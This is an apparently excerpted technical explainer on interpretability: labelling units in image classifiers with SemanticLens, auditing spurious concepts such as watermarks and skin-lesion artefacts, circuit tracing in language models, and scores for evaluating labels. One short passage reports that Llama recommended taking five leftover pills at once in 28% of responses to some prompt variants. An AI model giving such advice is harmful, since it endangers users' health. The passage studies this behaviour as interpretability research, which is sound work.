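1. From a unit to example images. The system collects the images that activate the unit most, usually 30 for an ImageNet model. CRP shows which pixels the unit responded to, and the system crops each image to that area.
2. From example images to a vector. A vision-language model F, such as CLIP, turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the system averages these lists over the n crops: ϑ = (F(x₁) + … + F(xₙ)) / n.
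3. From a prediction to units. CRP calculates each unit's relevance for one output. To describe a class, Dreyer and colleagues record the unit's highest relevance on any test image of that class.

Cropping helps separate concepts that occur together, which is hard to do with concept induction. A unit for noses and a unit for eyes are active on nearly the same photographs of faces, but the crops show noses for one and eyes for the other. Averaging then weakens whatever only a few crops contain, such as a patch of grass behind three of the 30 wheels.

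CLIP places texts in the same space as images, so one score serves for both search and labelling. For a unit's vector ϑ and the vector t of a text, it is

a(ϑ, t) = cos(ϑ, t) − cos(ϑ, t₀),

where t₀ is the vector of an "empty" prompt such as "an image of", which WWW also subtracts. To search, the user chooses a text and looks for the units with the highest scores. To label a unit, the system looks for the text with the highest score, and leaves the unit unlabelled if that score is below a threshold.

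The subtraction corrects for units that resemble any prompt about images. Suppose unit A has a cosine similarity of 0.24 to "an image of a wheel" and unit B has 0.23, but their similarities to the empty prompt are 0.23 and 0.17. Their scores are then 0.01 and 0.06, so a search for wheels ranks B first. When a unit is being labelled, the subtracted term is the same for every candidate text, so it affects whether the highest-scoring text counts as a match but not which text scores highest. Dreyer and colleagues set the threshold for a match at 0.01 in one analysis and 0.025 in another, so a unit whose highest score is 0.02 would have a label in the first and none in the second.

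Dreyer and colleagues mainly study ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier. A search for "person" found one unit for hijabs and another for dark skin, and a search for "watermark" found units for text superimposed on photographs. Researchers using CRP had found such units only by chance. (Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute behind SemanticLens, runs an interactive demo of the search.) In the last layer of ResNet50v2, 146 of the 2,048 units matched "dog" and 34 matched "insect", but none matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford. Dreyer and colleagues interpret this as a gap that more training data might fill. But the network may represent a breed by several units together, or the vision-language model may not recognise the breed from crops.

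Units from different networks can be plotted on the same map. An older ResNet50, trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), had one unit for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat. ResNet50v2, trained for 600 epochs, had a unit for the Komondor alone.

SemanticLens's labels are not clearly better than earlier ones. Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 images for each label and measured how strongly the images activated the unit, on a scale where the best available label scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Across five networks and three vocabularies, SemanticLens averaged 0.54 at its best setting and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.59. SemanticLens did better on a vocabulary of objects and their parts, where cropping probably helps, and worse on Broden's labels in the older VGG networks. Its main advantage is that it connects labels to relevance.

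### The class "Ox"

For the ImageNet class "Ox", Dreyer and colleagues selected the ResNet50v2 units that were relevant enough to the class and labelled them from a list of texts such as "horns", "long fur", "grass" and "pulling carts". They grouped units with the same label, then used CRP to calculate how relevant each group in the last layer was to "Ox", and how relevant each group in the layer below was to the groups above it. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are labelled groups and the links show how much relevance passes between them.

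One highly relevant node was "wheel". The wheels in this class come from ox carts, so they are a less reasonable clue here than they would be for a sports car. Another was "long fur", which drew on a "grass" node in the layer below. The team infers from this link that the node responds to long-haired animals on green grass, which readers could not tell from its label alone.

Some relevant units matched the empty prompt at least as well as any text on the list. The team looked at these units' example images and found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which accompany oxen in the ImageNet photographs. Unlike TCAV, SemanticLens found these units without anyone having to suspect the concepts first. A person still has to look at the images, but SemanticLens narrows the search to relevant units that have no label.

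This depends on the list and the threshold. If "tree" had been on the list, the palm-tree unit might have received that label and attracted no attention. The paper also gives the number 179 to both the "long fur" unit and the "Indian person" unit in the same layer. This may be a misprint. If not, one unit had a plausible label that concealed part of what it responds to.

Relevance scores for other classes showed how far each problem extended:

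| Unit's images show | Other classes where the unit is highly relevant |
|---|---|
| Indian people | Butcher shop, scale, rickshaw |
| Palm trees | Thatch, bell cote, swimming trunks |
| Watermarks | Lakeland terrier, bulletproof vest, safe |

The CRP researchers had found that VGG-16 uses watermarks to predict the class "safe". Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so the problem probably comes from the photographs rather than either network's design.

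To turn this description into an audit, the team wrote one list of valid concepts for "Ox", including "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and one of spurious concepts, which now included the three discoveries. Each unit gets two scores:

- a_valid is its highest score a(ϑ, t) for any text on the valid list.
- a_spur is its highest score for any text on the spurious list.

In an ideal model, every relevant unit would have a positive a_valid and a negative a_spur. In ResNet50v2, some relevant units matched "curved horns" or "short, rough fur", but others matched "palm tree", "Indian person" or "cart". Units that match neither list need further inspection, since they may represent something valid that nobody listed.

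The audit leaves out every unit whose relevance for "Ox" never reaches 2.8%. This threshold is low for ResNet50v2, where one unit reached 60.8% on one image. It may exclude much more from VGG-16, where no unit exceeded 8.0%. CRP's developers found that relevance in a VGG-16 layer was spread over dozens of channels, so an audit of such a network could miss many small contributions.

The team also tested how much the spurious concepts affect the model's output, because a match with a concept does not show this. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of the spurious concepts without oxen, and compared the pictures' "Ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. Their measure, separability, is the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. It is 1 if the model always scores the ox photograph higher and 0.5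 if the model does no better than chance.

Separability stayed above 0.98 when each picture contained one spurious concept (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart). It fell to 0.91 when each picture contained all three, and "Ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of those pictures. No single concept misled the model often, so an audit that tested them one at a time would have missed most of the problem.

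A comparison with VGG-16 supports the palm-tree label. The audit had found reliance on palm trees only in the ResNet. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart in a savanna, separability fell below 0.9 for both networks. The ResNet reacted much more strongly than VGG-16 when the setting changed to palm trees. However, the test changes the images, not the units, so it can't show that the labelled units caused the higher scores. Another weakness is that an image generator may add an animal to a picture of a cart, because carts and oxen occur together in its training data.

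### Twenty-six more classes

Dreyer and colleagues then audited ResNet50v2 on 26 further classes, using a list of expected features for each. The list for "screwdriver" included "metallic shaft" and "rubber grip". Every class had at least one relevant unit that did not match a valid concept. Snow was relevant for "shovel", children for "screwdriver", and Black people for "steel drum". The "steel drum" result came from the dark-skin unit that the search for "person" had found. That unit's influence on "steel drum" suggests that the classifier treats a person's appearance as evidence about an object, although having a unit for dark skin is not necessarily a fault.

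These results are good evidence that the classifier often uses context, but they don't measure how much. A unit counts as relevant if it contributed strongly on any one test image, so an unusual photograph can make a class fail. The result also depends on what Dreyer and colleagues listed as valid. Their list for "red fox" includes "running through snow" and their list for "honeycomb" includes "bees crawling over it", while snow counts against "shovel". They describe the test with generated pictures only for "Ox", so for the other classes the audit is best treated as a list of suspicions to check.

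A poor result can also mean that the units are hard to interpret, in which case the audit doesn't show whether the model reasons badly. VGG-16 matched valid concepts less well than larger, more accurate networks, partly because many of its units matched neither list. Some of those units respond to several unrelated things, and others to abstract properties such as a silvery texture.

### Repairing a skin-cancer model

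Medical images give a clearer standard for what a model should use. Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving, or change over time). Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions, to classify images as melanoma or "other". They labelled its units with WhyLesionCLIP, a vision-language model trained on skin lesions. The vocabulary covered the ABCDE rule, signs of other conditions, and artefacts reported in earlier studies, such as hairs, rulers, plasters and red skin.

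Several units matched accepted signs of melanoma, including "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks", while others matched artefacts. Units for red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "other", and units for measuring scales counted slightly more towards melanoma. The test set contains no melanomas with red skin or plasters, so a model that classifies a lesion as harmless whenever either appears loses no accuracy there. In practice, such a model could miss a melanoma with a plaster next to it.

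The team tried two repairs, pruning and retraining. Pruning sets chosen units to zero without further training, and the team pruned the 40 of the 512 units in the penultimate layer whose labels named artefacts. For retraining, they looked at the images that most activated the artefact units, removed the training photographs that contained artefacts, and then pasted artificial artefacts onto training images at random, so that an artefact no longer indicated either answer.

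Both repairs improved accuracy on a test set without artefacts. Dreyer and colleagues report that accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, but they do not give separate figures for the two methods in the text. The full test set has only 2,533 images. Even if half of them showed melanoma, the gain would be about 18 more correctly classified images, which is weak evidence of a better model.

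They then added artefacts to clean test images, copying rulers and plasters from real photographs and imitating red skin by mixing 30% of a uniform pink into every pixel. Pruning made the model only slightly less sensitive to the artefacts. The red tint still lowered the pruned model's accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining made the model much less sensitive to all three.

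The direction of that drop is puzzling, because if red skin counts towards "other", a red tint should make non-melanoma images easier to classify and melanomas harder. The text may have the two groups the wrong way round. Or the tint may have changed the apparent colour of the lesions as well as the surrounding skin, in which case the test measured more than reliance on red skin.

Whatever the explanation, the labels correctly identified concepts that affected the model but did not identify everything that encoded them. The 472 remaining units could still encode redness, either too weakly for any one unit to get the label or in combinations that labelling unit by unit can't detect. The label "red skin" is evidence that a unit represents red skin, but pruning the units with that label works only if the model represents red skin almost nowhere else. Pruning can also remove a unit that does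 something useful, such as the watermark channel in the CRP study, which also detected whiskers.

Labels seem to be a better guide to the training data. The images that activate an artefact unit show which photographs to remove and what to vary during retraining, even if the list of units is incomplete. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with a labelled direction in *From What to How*. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the image vectors of WhyLesionCLIP. Two sparse autoencoder features for red or pink backgrounds were among the most influential, with average relevances of 4.9% and 2.8%. Changing the amount of red in the images reduced accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected from the relevance scores.

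They then trained a new classifier while adding random amounts of the "red" direction to the image vectors, so that red no longer helped to predict the answer. Adding red now reduced melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. The label was useful because it identified what to randomise. Pruning would have required the researchers to find every place where the model stored the information.

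### Another model's idea of similarity

An audit with SemanticLens compares the model with a list of human concepts, using a second neural network to measure similarity. The choice of this second network affects the scores. In the test with generated images, SemanticLens scored 0.54 with a compact version of CLIP called Mobile-CLIP and 0.49 with a version trained on the LAION collection of web images. Leaving out phrases such as "a photograph of a" lowered both scores by about 0.05.

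The most troubling mistakes look like the faults an audit is meant to find. Audits check whether a model confuses an object with whatever usually accompanies it, and vision-language models make the same confusion. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) cites evidence that such correlations are widespread in CLIP, and that CLIP can give a concept that an image only suggests about as high a score as one it shows. A unit that responds to the yoke on an ox's neck could therefore be labelled "cart" although none of its crops shows a cart, and the audit would then report that the model relies on carts.

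*Contrastive Semantic Projection* documents real mistakes of this kind. SemanticLens labelled a unit for spider webs "spider" and a unit for a species of palm "resort area". The paper's remedy pairs each activating image with a similar one that barely activates the unit, and subtracts what the two have in common:

v = x⁺ − γ (x⁺ · x⁻) x⁻.

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the vectors of the two images, each of length one, and γ sets the strength of the subtraction. For example, in a space with one axis for webs and one for spiders, the activating image might be (0.6, 0.8) and the similar image, a spider without a web, might be (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.8, so with γ = 1 the result is (0.6, 0), and the label changes from "spider" to "web".

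In tests on four sets of units, images generated from the new labels activated the units 14% more strongly on average than those generated from SemanticLens's labels. But the method can subtract too much. One unit responded to elephants, and its similar images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the unit's label became "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 produced a label with the right animal.

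The results on skin lesions are less encouraging for medical audits. The researchers labelled 64 sparse autoencoder features from WhyLesionCLIP and used another dermatology model to estimate how well each label fitted each image. For SemanticLens's labels, the correlation between these estimates and the features' activations averaged 0.16 to 0.20, depending on the vocabulary. The best contrastive version reached 0.25. These low correlations suggest that an auditor should inspect the images behind a label such as "irregular streaks" before relying on it. They do not prove that most labels are wrong, because the dermatology model also makes mistakes and these are different units from those in the VGG-16 audit.

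In medicine, a specialised labelling model is still preferable to a general one. For breast X-rays, *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) uses a vision-language model trained on mammograms to label the units of other networks. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that a labelling model with its own biases would distort the analysis.

Auditing the labelling model itself is one response. Besides the melanoma classifier, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues examined several general CLIP models, using sparse autoencoder features as the units. For each class, they recorded how relevant each feature normally is, as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They then looked at images from other classes that the model confidently assigned to that class, and flagged any feature whose relevance R was far above normal:

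z = (R − μ) / σ > 3.

If a feature normally has a relevance of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a relevance of 4 gives z = 4, and the method flags it. People then inspected the flagged features and found more than 220 failure cases. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine), and others from compound names such as "Egyptian cat". The rest came from text visible in the image or from spurious visual clues. A label that depends on a text vector can inherit any of these faults. For example, "crane" might be the best match for a unit without showing whether the unit detects the bird or the machine. The researchers labelled the features in this audit with another version of CLIP, which they note may have similar flaws.

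The melanoma result does not by itself discredit the SemanticLens audit, even though WhyLesionCLIP supplied the audit's labels. WhyLesionCLIP's vectors contain information about redness, which a labelling model needs to recognise a unit for red skin. The shortcut appeared when a classifier learned to identify melanomas from those vectors. The labels would be wrong only if WhyLesionCLIP had a more specific fault, such as placing the text "irregular border" too close to images of pale skin.

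Editing the images can provide a check that doesn't depend on CLIP's similarity scores. *LINE* (2026), in which a language model proposes and revises labels, tests them by using an image generator to remove only the object a label names. Removing the volcano from images for one unit, and the steam train from images for another, reduced the units' activations almost to zero. The same edit could test the "Ox" audit. If erasing the cart didn't change the activation of the "cart" unit, the label would be at fault. If it reduced the activation but not the "Ox" score, the unit's relevance would be in doubt.

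## Labelled units in language-model circuits

As with image classifiers, researchers label a language model's units once, using text from a large corpus, and reuse the labels to explain the model's output for individual prompts. An answer can depend on intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a list of relevant units often doesn't fully explain it. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, continues with "Austin". It may represent Texas along the way, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. To find out which, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that together produce the output.

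### Building an attribution graph

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process each token separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn this computation into an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the units active on one prompt, and the edges between them show how much each unit contributes to another. The paper comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude.

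The units in these circuits are learned features instead of neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A separate network called a cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers using features that are rarely active. Each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

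Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the test used only prompts that the original completed correctly and with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of them. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the true one, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

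Fixing the attention patterns also makes the edges simple to calculate. Each edge is an activation times a weight, as in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, except that here the weight applies only to this prompt. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature gets input from a "Dallas" feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), a "state" feature (activation 3, weight 0.2) and an error node that contributes 0.4. The total is 2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3, so "Dallas" supplies two thirds of it. The error node's 13% remains unexplained because error nodes have no labels and no incoming edges.

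The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the method next removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. To calculate influence, it converts each node's incoming edges into shares of its total input, multiplies the shares along every path to the output, and adds the products. If the "Dallas" feature supplies 67% of the input to the "Texas" feature, and "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.4 along this path. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70 on a measure of how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. A looser setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87.

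People then label the remaining features and manually group those that play a similar role on the prompt into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. When the model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and they mattered only because the word starts with D. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, the group for Jordan and other celebrities included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A group's name is therefore a local explanation, even though the evidence for each feature's label comes from a large corpus.

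### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In the main chain, the "Dallas" group promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". ("Say" marks features that make a particular output more likely.) The "capital" group promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The model seems to combine this two-step reasoning, in which it works out the state, with a more direct association.

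The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the best evidence for the Texas step, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would not be expected to name California's capital. Swapping in a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

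Effects on other features are weaker evidence than effects on the output, because the intervention holds part of the network fixed, which guarantees that some of the effects on earlier features match the graph. In a broader test by Ameisen and colleagues, the graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect that removing one feature had on another. But the responses of the corrected replacement model and the original model became less similar as the effects of an intervention passed through more layers.

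The Dallas graph is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Attention is a common reason for failure. When a multiple-choice question asked what year World War II ended, Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph showed that the answer drew on tokens near option B, but not why attention selected that option. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe later replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

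### Can single neurons be the units?

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation, and its errors leave gaps in every graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Using the model's own neurons as units requires no further training and leaves no reconstruction error. But a single neuron may have no meaning of its own, because the same information can be written in many coordinate systems.

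*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates this with a network that represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If the network has no nonlinear steps, someone could convert it to use (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) instead without changing its behaviour. The first coordinate stands for "noun" in the original network, but all three concepts affect it in the converted one, so no single label would fit.

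An MLP layer computes a weighted sum for each neuron and passes each sum separately through a nonlinear function. The results are the MLP activations, with one number per neuron. A second set of weights then mixes these numbers into the MLP output, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

A rotation before the nonlinear step changes the result. The simplest nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the sums (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating the sums first, by replacing (x, y) with (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y), gives (1, −3). The function turns this into (1, 0), and undoing the rotation gives (0.6, 0.8) instead of (3, 0). Replacing the neurons with other directions would therefore change what the network computes. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis. The MLP output, by contrast, is a plain weighted sum, so the weights before and after it could absorb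 a rotation without changing the model's behavior.

A privileged basis makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that nonlinear functions promote this alignment somewhat, and add that some neurons still have several meanings. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely concepts match neurons.

### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

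Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using MLP outputs to represent them instead of MLP activations. They compared the two on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". The team ranked units by their estimated contribution to this preference, kept the top ones as the circuit and fixed the rest at their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

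(m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none)),

where m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, and "none" means that every unit is fixed at its average. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 for "none" and 4.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.8 / 4, or 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit's units and leaves the others free. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

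Circuits made of MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of MLP activations. Neurons still did slightly worse than sparse autoencoder features until the team used RelP, a form of relevance propagation, to estimate contributions. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

This is good evidence that neuron circuits can be small, but the task is narrow. Fixing a neuron at its average removes only what varies between the test sentences. Anything the model does identically for all of them, such as recognising that a verb should come next, can remain. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to choose between singular and plural, but not necessarily to produce the verb on their own.

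Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features performed much better than neurons, but they kept only neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold, and a weakly active neuron can still have a large effect. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison did not apply the same tracing method to the full set of neurons.

They also repeated the Dallas example in the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. After excluding 12 neurons that are always active, they found 257 with high contributions. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the Haiku graph, but the match is less surprising because the team selected neurons by their labels and knew which groups to expect. The explanation also leaves out the other 234 neurons.

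The interventions are better evidence. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model answer with the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Small circuits with poor labels

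Faithfulness and completeness don't depend on the labels, so shuffling the labels among the 200 neurons would leave both scores unchanged. Arora and colleagues give examples of how far a label can be from a neuron's role. They examined neurons from a larger agreement circuit by hand, alongside automatic labels from an earlier project. That project had used a version of the explain-then-simulate loop to choose the best of 20 candidates for each label. Each label covers only positive or only negative activations.

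| Neuron | Automatic label, in brief | Reading by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, number 4140 (positive) | Words for qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 19, number 12056 (negative) | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" |
| Layer 30, number 11158 (positive) | The words "it" and "may" | The singular pronoun "it" |

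The readings by hand show why these neurons matter for agreement. The first two automatic labels have no apparent connection to singular or plural, so someone who relied on them might dismiss the neurons as noise. In the capital example, the "Dallas" group includes a neuron whose label is mainly about Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un".

*ADAG*, a follow-up by the same researchers, suggests one cause. Labelling methods usually rely on the text close to where a neuron is active, but the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

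A label can also be too broad. In arithmetic, researchers can catch this error by testing a feature on every two-digit sum. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. From text examples alone, they had mistaken it for a feature that detects answers ending in 5. That label fits every sum that activates the feature, since 6 + 9 = 15, but such a feature should also respond to 7 + 8.

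They also show that no feature can detect a sum in general directly from the two numbers. Its input before the nonlinear step, f, is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the answer isn't 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, and these are easy to confuse with features for the answer.

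Even correctly labelled features may not affect the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied a small model, Pythia-70M, and found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb.

### From single prompts to the whole model

Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as finding units and connections that are valid for every input, and acknowledge that their attribution graphs are valid only locally. The weights in a graph change from prompt to prompt because they depend on the attention patterns. The features also differ between prompts. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The graphs can also miss features whose suppression mattered, because they normally show only active features.

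The researchers tried to calculate connections that hold across prompts. If attention is left out, each pair of features has a fixed weight, V. Many of the largest weights link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. A correction called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution) takes this into account:

TWERA = V · E[a(t)a(s)] / E[a(t)],

where a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target features, and E is the average over a large sample of text. If the target has an activation of 2 on one token in ten, and the source has an activation of 3 on those tokens, the correction multiplies V by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If the two are never active together, the result is 0 however large V is. This removed many meaningless connections, but it also removes real ones in which one feature keeps another inactive. Restricting the analysis to addition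 problems worked better. Most of the fixed weights then made sense, and features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both fed features for numbers ending in 5.

Other methods combine results from several prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) varies the wording of a single fact and drops features that change in different directions in different versions. It combines each remaining feature's scores Φ from m versions as

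((Φ₁^ρ + … + Φₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ).

Setting ρ to ½ favours features that recur across versions, while setting it to 2 favours features that are strong in any one version. With four versions, a feature that scores 1 in each gets 1 at either setting. A feature that scores 4 in one version and 0 in the rest gets 0.25 when ρ is ½ and 2 when ρ is 2. The result depends less on the wording of the prompt, but it still concerns only one fact.

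*ADAG* covers a whole set of prompts by clustering neurons whose activations depend on similar input tokens and have similar effects on the output. On the capital questions, switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

They also studied variants of a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once, and found that some labels were misleading. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. Going by the labels, switching off the cluster "medication safety deflection" should raise this rate, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should lower it. Instead, the first lowered it to 0% and the second raised it to 56%.

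Automatic grouping makes it practical to examine many more prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Its method gives the feature labels to a language model, which forms the groups, and costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, but its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known structure.

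The researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia text, used a language model to select ten for review, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers interpret this as a sign of planning. Suppressing the river features could test that interpretation.

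## Testing a label against the unit's activations

Labelling a unit "river" means claiming that it is active when the input involves rivers and inactive otherwise. Researchers can test this claim without changing the network by comparing the unit's activations with the presence of the concept across many inputs. Choosing a score for this comparison is the hard part, because many common scores are nearly perfect for labels that are much too broad or much too narrow.

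### Two vectors and a score

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe almost all existing tests of this kind with one framework, NeuronEval. It has three parts:

- The activation vector lists the unit's activation on each input in a probing dataset.
- The concept vector lists, for the same inputs, whether the concept is present, or how likely it is to be present.
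- A score measures how well the two vectors match.

In Network Dissection, the concept vector comes from labelled pixels and the score is IoU. In the explain-then-simulate loop, the concept vector is the simulator's list of predictions and the score is a correlation. When crowd workers judge a unit's top images, each entry in the concept vector is the share of workers who see the concept in that image. The framework lets researchers study the choice of score separately from the source of the concept vector. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise testing a label on different inputs from those that produced it, since a label can fit its own examples by chance.

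Their example is a unit that responds to pets. The probing dataset has six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Four possible labels get these scores:

| Label | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
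| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of active inputs that contain the concept. All three active images show animals, so "animal" has perfect recall, although half of the animals don't activate the unit. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. Both dogs activate it, so "dog" has perfect precision, although the cat activates it too. Both kinds of mistake lower IoU, so only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

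These definitions treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Agrawal and colleagues instead treated the unit as a detector of the concept, so their precision is NeuronEval's recall, and vice versa. Both conventions are common in this literature, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one applies.

If crowd workers rate only a unit's top images, their ratings measure just the label's recall. Researchers like this design because nobody has to look at the thousands of images that barely activate the unit. But for the pets unit, the workers would agree that every top image shows an animal, so the label "animal" would pass even though it is too broad.

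### Removing half the marks, or doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks. Both start with a correct concept vector, which has a 1 for every input that contains the concept and a 0 for the rest. The missing labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

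Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and the right label marks exactly those 10. Removing half of the marks leaves 5, and doubling them adds 10 marks on inputs where the unit is inactive. The scores change as follows:

| Score | Right label | Half the marks removed | Marks doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
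| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the unit agree. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random active input has a higher value in the concept vector than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. The mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on those without it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

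The table shows why rare activation causes most of the failures. The unit is inactive on 9,990 inputs, and even the doubled label is correct on 9,980 of them. Accuracy counts all of these, so ten mistakes hardly affect it. If a unit is active on a share γ of the inputs, doubling the marks lowers accuracy by only γ. AUC also changes little, because ten wrong marks are a tiny fraction of the inactive inputs. IoU and F1 exclude inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept absent, so the number of such inputs doesn't affect them. When half of the inputs activate a unit, the extra marks noticeably change almost every score. Recall is the exception, since it is computed only on inputs that activate the unit.

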